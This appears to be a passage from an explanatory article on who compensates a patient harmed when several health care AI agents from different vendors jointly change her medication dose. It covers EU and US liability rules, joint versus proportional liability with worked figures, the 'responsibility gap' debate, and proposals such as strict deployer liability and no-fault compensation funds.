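Under the EU directive, a manufacturer cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to an injured patient, even if she signed them. The directive does let a small software company and a manufacturer that builds the company's software into its product agree that the manufacturer will not recover the cost of compensation from the company, but this agreement does not affect the patient's claim.

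American patients have less uniform protection. Courts often refuse to enforce waivers of liability for negligent medical care, but a monitoring company's terms might require patients to bring claims in private arbitration rather than in court.

Contracts also affect safety. A vendor that pays at most €50,000 for a serious injury has less reason to spend money on preventing one, while the clinic that pays the rest cannot fix the agent. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts allocate responsibility for safety updates and give them access to the information they would need to defend against a claim. A right to vendor A's logs could be worth more to a clinic than a slightly higher liability cap.

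### When one company cannot pay

Suppose the woman's damages are €400,000 and the court finds vendor A 50% responsible, the scale's maker 30% and vendor B 20%. The scale's maker is insolvent and uninsured.

| Party | Share | Each owes the whole | Each owes only its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 50% | Up to €400,000 | €200,000 |
| Scale's maker | 30% | Cannot pay | Cannot pay |
| Vendor B | 20% | Up to €400,000 | €80,000 |
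| **The woman receives** | | **€400,000** | **€280,000** |

If each party owes the whole, which lawyers call joint and several liability, she can collect the full €400,000 from either solvent vendor, but no more than that in total. The vendors then divide the bill between themselves. If they split the missing €120,000 in proportion to their own shares, vendor A pays about €285,700 and vendor B about €114,300.

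If each owes only its share, the woman loses the €120,000. The rule therefore determines who bears the risk that a company in the chain will fail. Under the EU directive, when several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it.

American states differ, and some combine the two rules. In California, defendants generally owe the whole of a patient's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only their own share of compensation for pain and suffering. If €100,000 of the woman's damages were for pain and suffering, she would receive:

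300,000 + (0.70 × 100,000) = €370,000

Vendor B could fairly complain that it was 20% responsible but, under joint liability, might have to pay for everything if vendor A failed too. Still, vendor B could choose its partners, ask for proof of insurance or refuse requests from companies without it. The woman did not choose any of these companies and may not have known that vendor B existed.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

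In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can control or predict their behaviour well enough to deserve blame for it. The problem seems worse when several agents act together.

In their narrative review, Xie and colleagues argue that health care agents that adjust to one another may do things that no developer programmed and no clinician had a chance to stop. This makes it harder to prove that anyone could have foreseen the harm, which negligence law usually requires. They also warn that investigators may be unable to reconstruct the decision without tamper-proof records, and that patients may have no clear way to seek redress.

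In one experiment it cites, users who worked with confident AI agents credited the system for successes but blamed themselves for failures. A nurse who approved a bad dose might likewise accept responsibility for a design fault she could not have seen.

Zhang, Mohindroo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, describe an "accountability vacuum" even when only one AI system is involved. They see no clear legal answer to who is responsible if an AI wrongly classifies a patient's chest pain as non-urgent and the patient has a heart attack. They want the law to divide responsibility among the clinician, the developer and the institution so that patients always have recourse.

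Others reply that whoever authorises an action remains answerable for it. Among the papers in the review, Reiter and colleagues argue that giving a machine more autonomy does not transfer ethical responsibility to it, so developers and clinicians stay accountable. A clinic that lets an agent prescribe has made a choice, even if it can't predict each prescription. The law already holds people responsible for risks they choose to take, such as keeping a dangerous animal, even if they can't predict the exact harm.

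The two sides are partly talking about different things, moral blame and legal liability. It may be impossible to find anyone who deserves moral blame for an unusual interaction between agents, but a legislature can still decide who pays for the harm. Product liability law has assigned liability in this way for decades, for defects that no individual employee could have prevented.

Existing theories of responsibility can handle the woman's case. Home scales were failing long before AI agents existed, and someone at the clinic decided that dose changes could go ahead without approval. She would struggle to prove what happened and to pay for experts to explain it. The review is better evidence that patients face this practical problem than that no one is responsible. Its papers mostly discuss ethics and governance, eight of the 21 are themselves reviews, and it reports no count of patients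 who failed to get compensation.

A gap in liability is more likely if agents from several vendors develop a way of working that none of the companies intended and no test could have revealed. A negligence claim could then fail against everyone. The EU directive would help, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. The clinic might still owe nothing under fault-based national law.

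### A named owner for each action

An organisation could name a person who answers for each type of action its agents take. At the woman's clinic, the head of the heart failure service might answer for all automatic changes to diuretics. The daughter would know whom to ask for an explanation, and the head of the service would have a reason to find out how the agent checks weights. One paper in Xie and colleagues' review goes further and proposes an "Ethical AI Officer", similar to an aviation safety inspector, who would audit agents before and during use.

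Naming an owner for an agent helps only if that person has the power to change or stop the system. Otherwise the organisation has just appointed someone to take the blame. The German clinicians Mache and colleagues interviewed already expected to answer for actions that an agent had started. Naming an owner also doesn't guarantee compensation, since the owner may have acted reasonably.

### Separate recommendation, authorisation and execution

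Another proposal is to have one party recommend an action, another authorise it and a third carry it out, with each answerable for its own part. Xie and colleagues describe a related arrangement in which agents may draft documents freely, but a person must explicitly authorise anything that affects treatment.

The roles in the woman's case were already separated in this way. The monitoring agent recommended the higher dose, the prescribing agent authorised it and the pharmacy agent carried it out. The separation failed because the prescribing agent added no evidence to the monitoring agent's request. For the separation to help, the authorising party would need its own source of information, such as a telephone call, and a person or organisation that accepts responsibility for the result.

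Some researchers would divide liability along similar lines, with vendors answering for technical accuracy within stated limits and clinicians for medical judgement. That division works when an agent misreads a number, but it works less well in the woman's case, because trusting a single scale was both a technical design choice and a medical judgement.

### Strict liability for deployers

Under strict liability, the clinic would have to compensate the woman even if it had not been careless, and could then try to recover the money from the vendors. She would have one obvious party to sue and would not need to reconstruct the exchange between the agents. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed something similar for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury, but the EU did not adopt it.

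Strict liability would also change what a clinic saves by skipping review. Take a clinic whose agents propose 20 dose changes a day, or 7,300 a year, and suppose one in 10,000 causes an injury that costs €400,000:

7,300 ÷ 10,000 × €400,000 = €292,000 a year

If a nurse spent ten minutes on each change at €50 an hour, review would cost about €61,000 a year. A clinic that had to pay for every injury would save money if review prevented more than about 21% of them. But if only one injured patient in ten proved fault, the clinic would expect to pay about €29,000 without review, which is less than review would cost. Although these figures are invented, the difficulty of proving fault does give clinics a financial reason to skip review.

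The main objection is that the clinic would pay for defects it could not find. Small clinics might stop using agents that help patients, or their insurers might make them stop. Compulsory insurance and an effective right to recover costs from vendors would reduce this problem. Liability caps in vendors' contracts would make it worse, so a law of this kind should probably restrict them.

### No-fault compensation

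A no-fault scheme pays injured patients from a common fund without deciding who was to blame. New Zealand's scheme covers injuries caused by treatment, and in return patients generally cannot sue for compensation. The EU directive allows countries to use such schemes, preferably without public money, when no liable party can be found or the liable parties are insolvent. A levy on vendors and deployers could fund the €120,000 that the woman would otherwise lose when the scale's maker failed.

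This suits people who cannot manage a lawsuit. The woman's daughter could submit hospital records and a list of prescriptions instead of suing several companies. She would still have to show that the treatment caused the injury, but not which agent or company was at fault.

A fund weakens the incentive to prevent harm if every company pays the same levy regardless of its record. Charging higher levies to companies with more injuries would help. A fund may also leave the family without an explanation, because its administrators have less reason to investigate if they don't need to establish fault. A duty to investigate and publish findings would help with that, but neither change would help a patient whose family never learns that an agent changed her dose.
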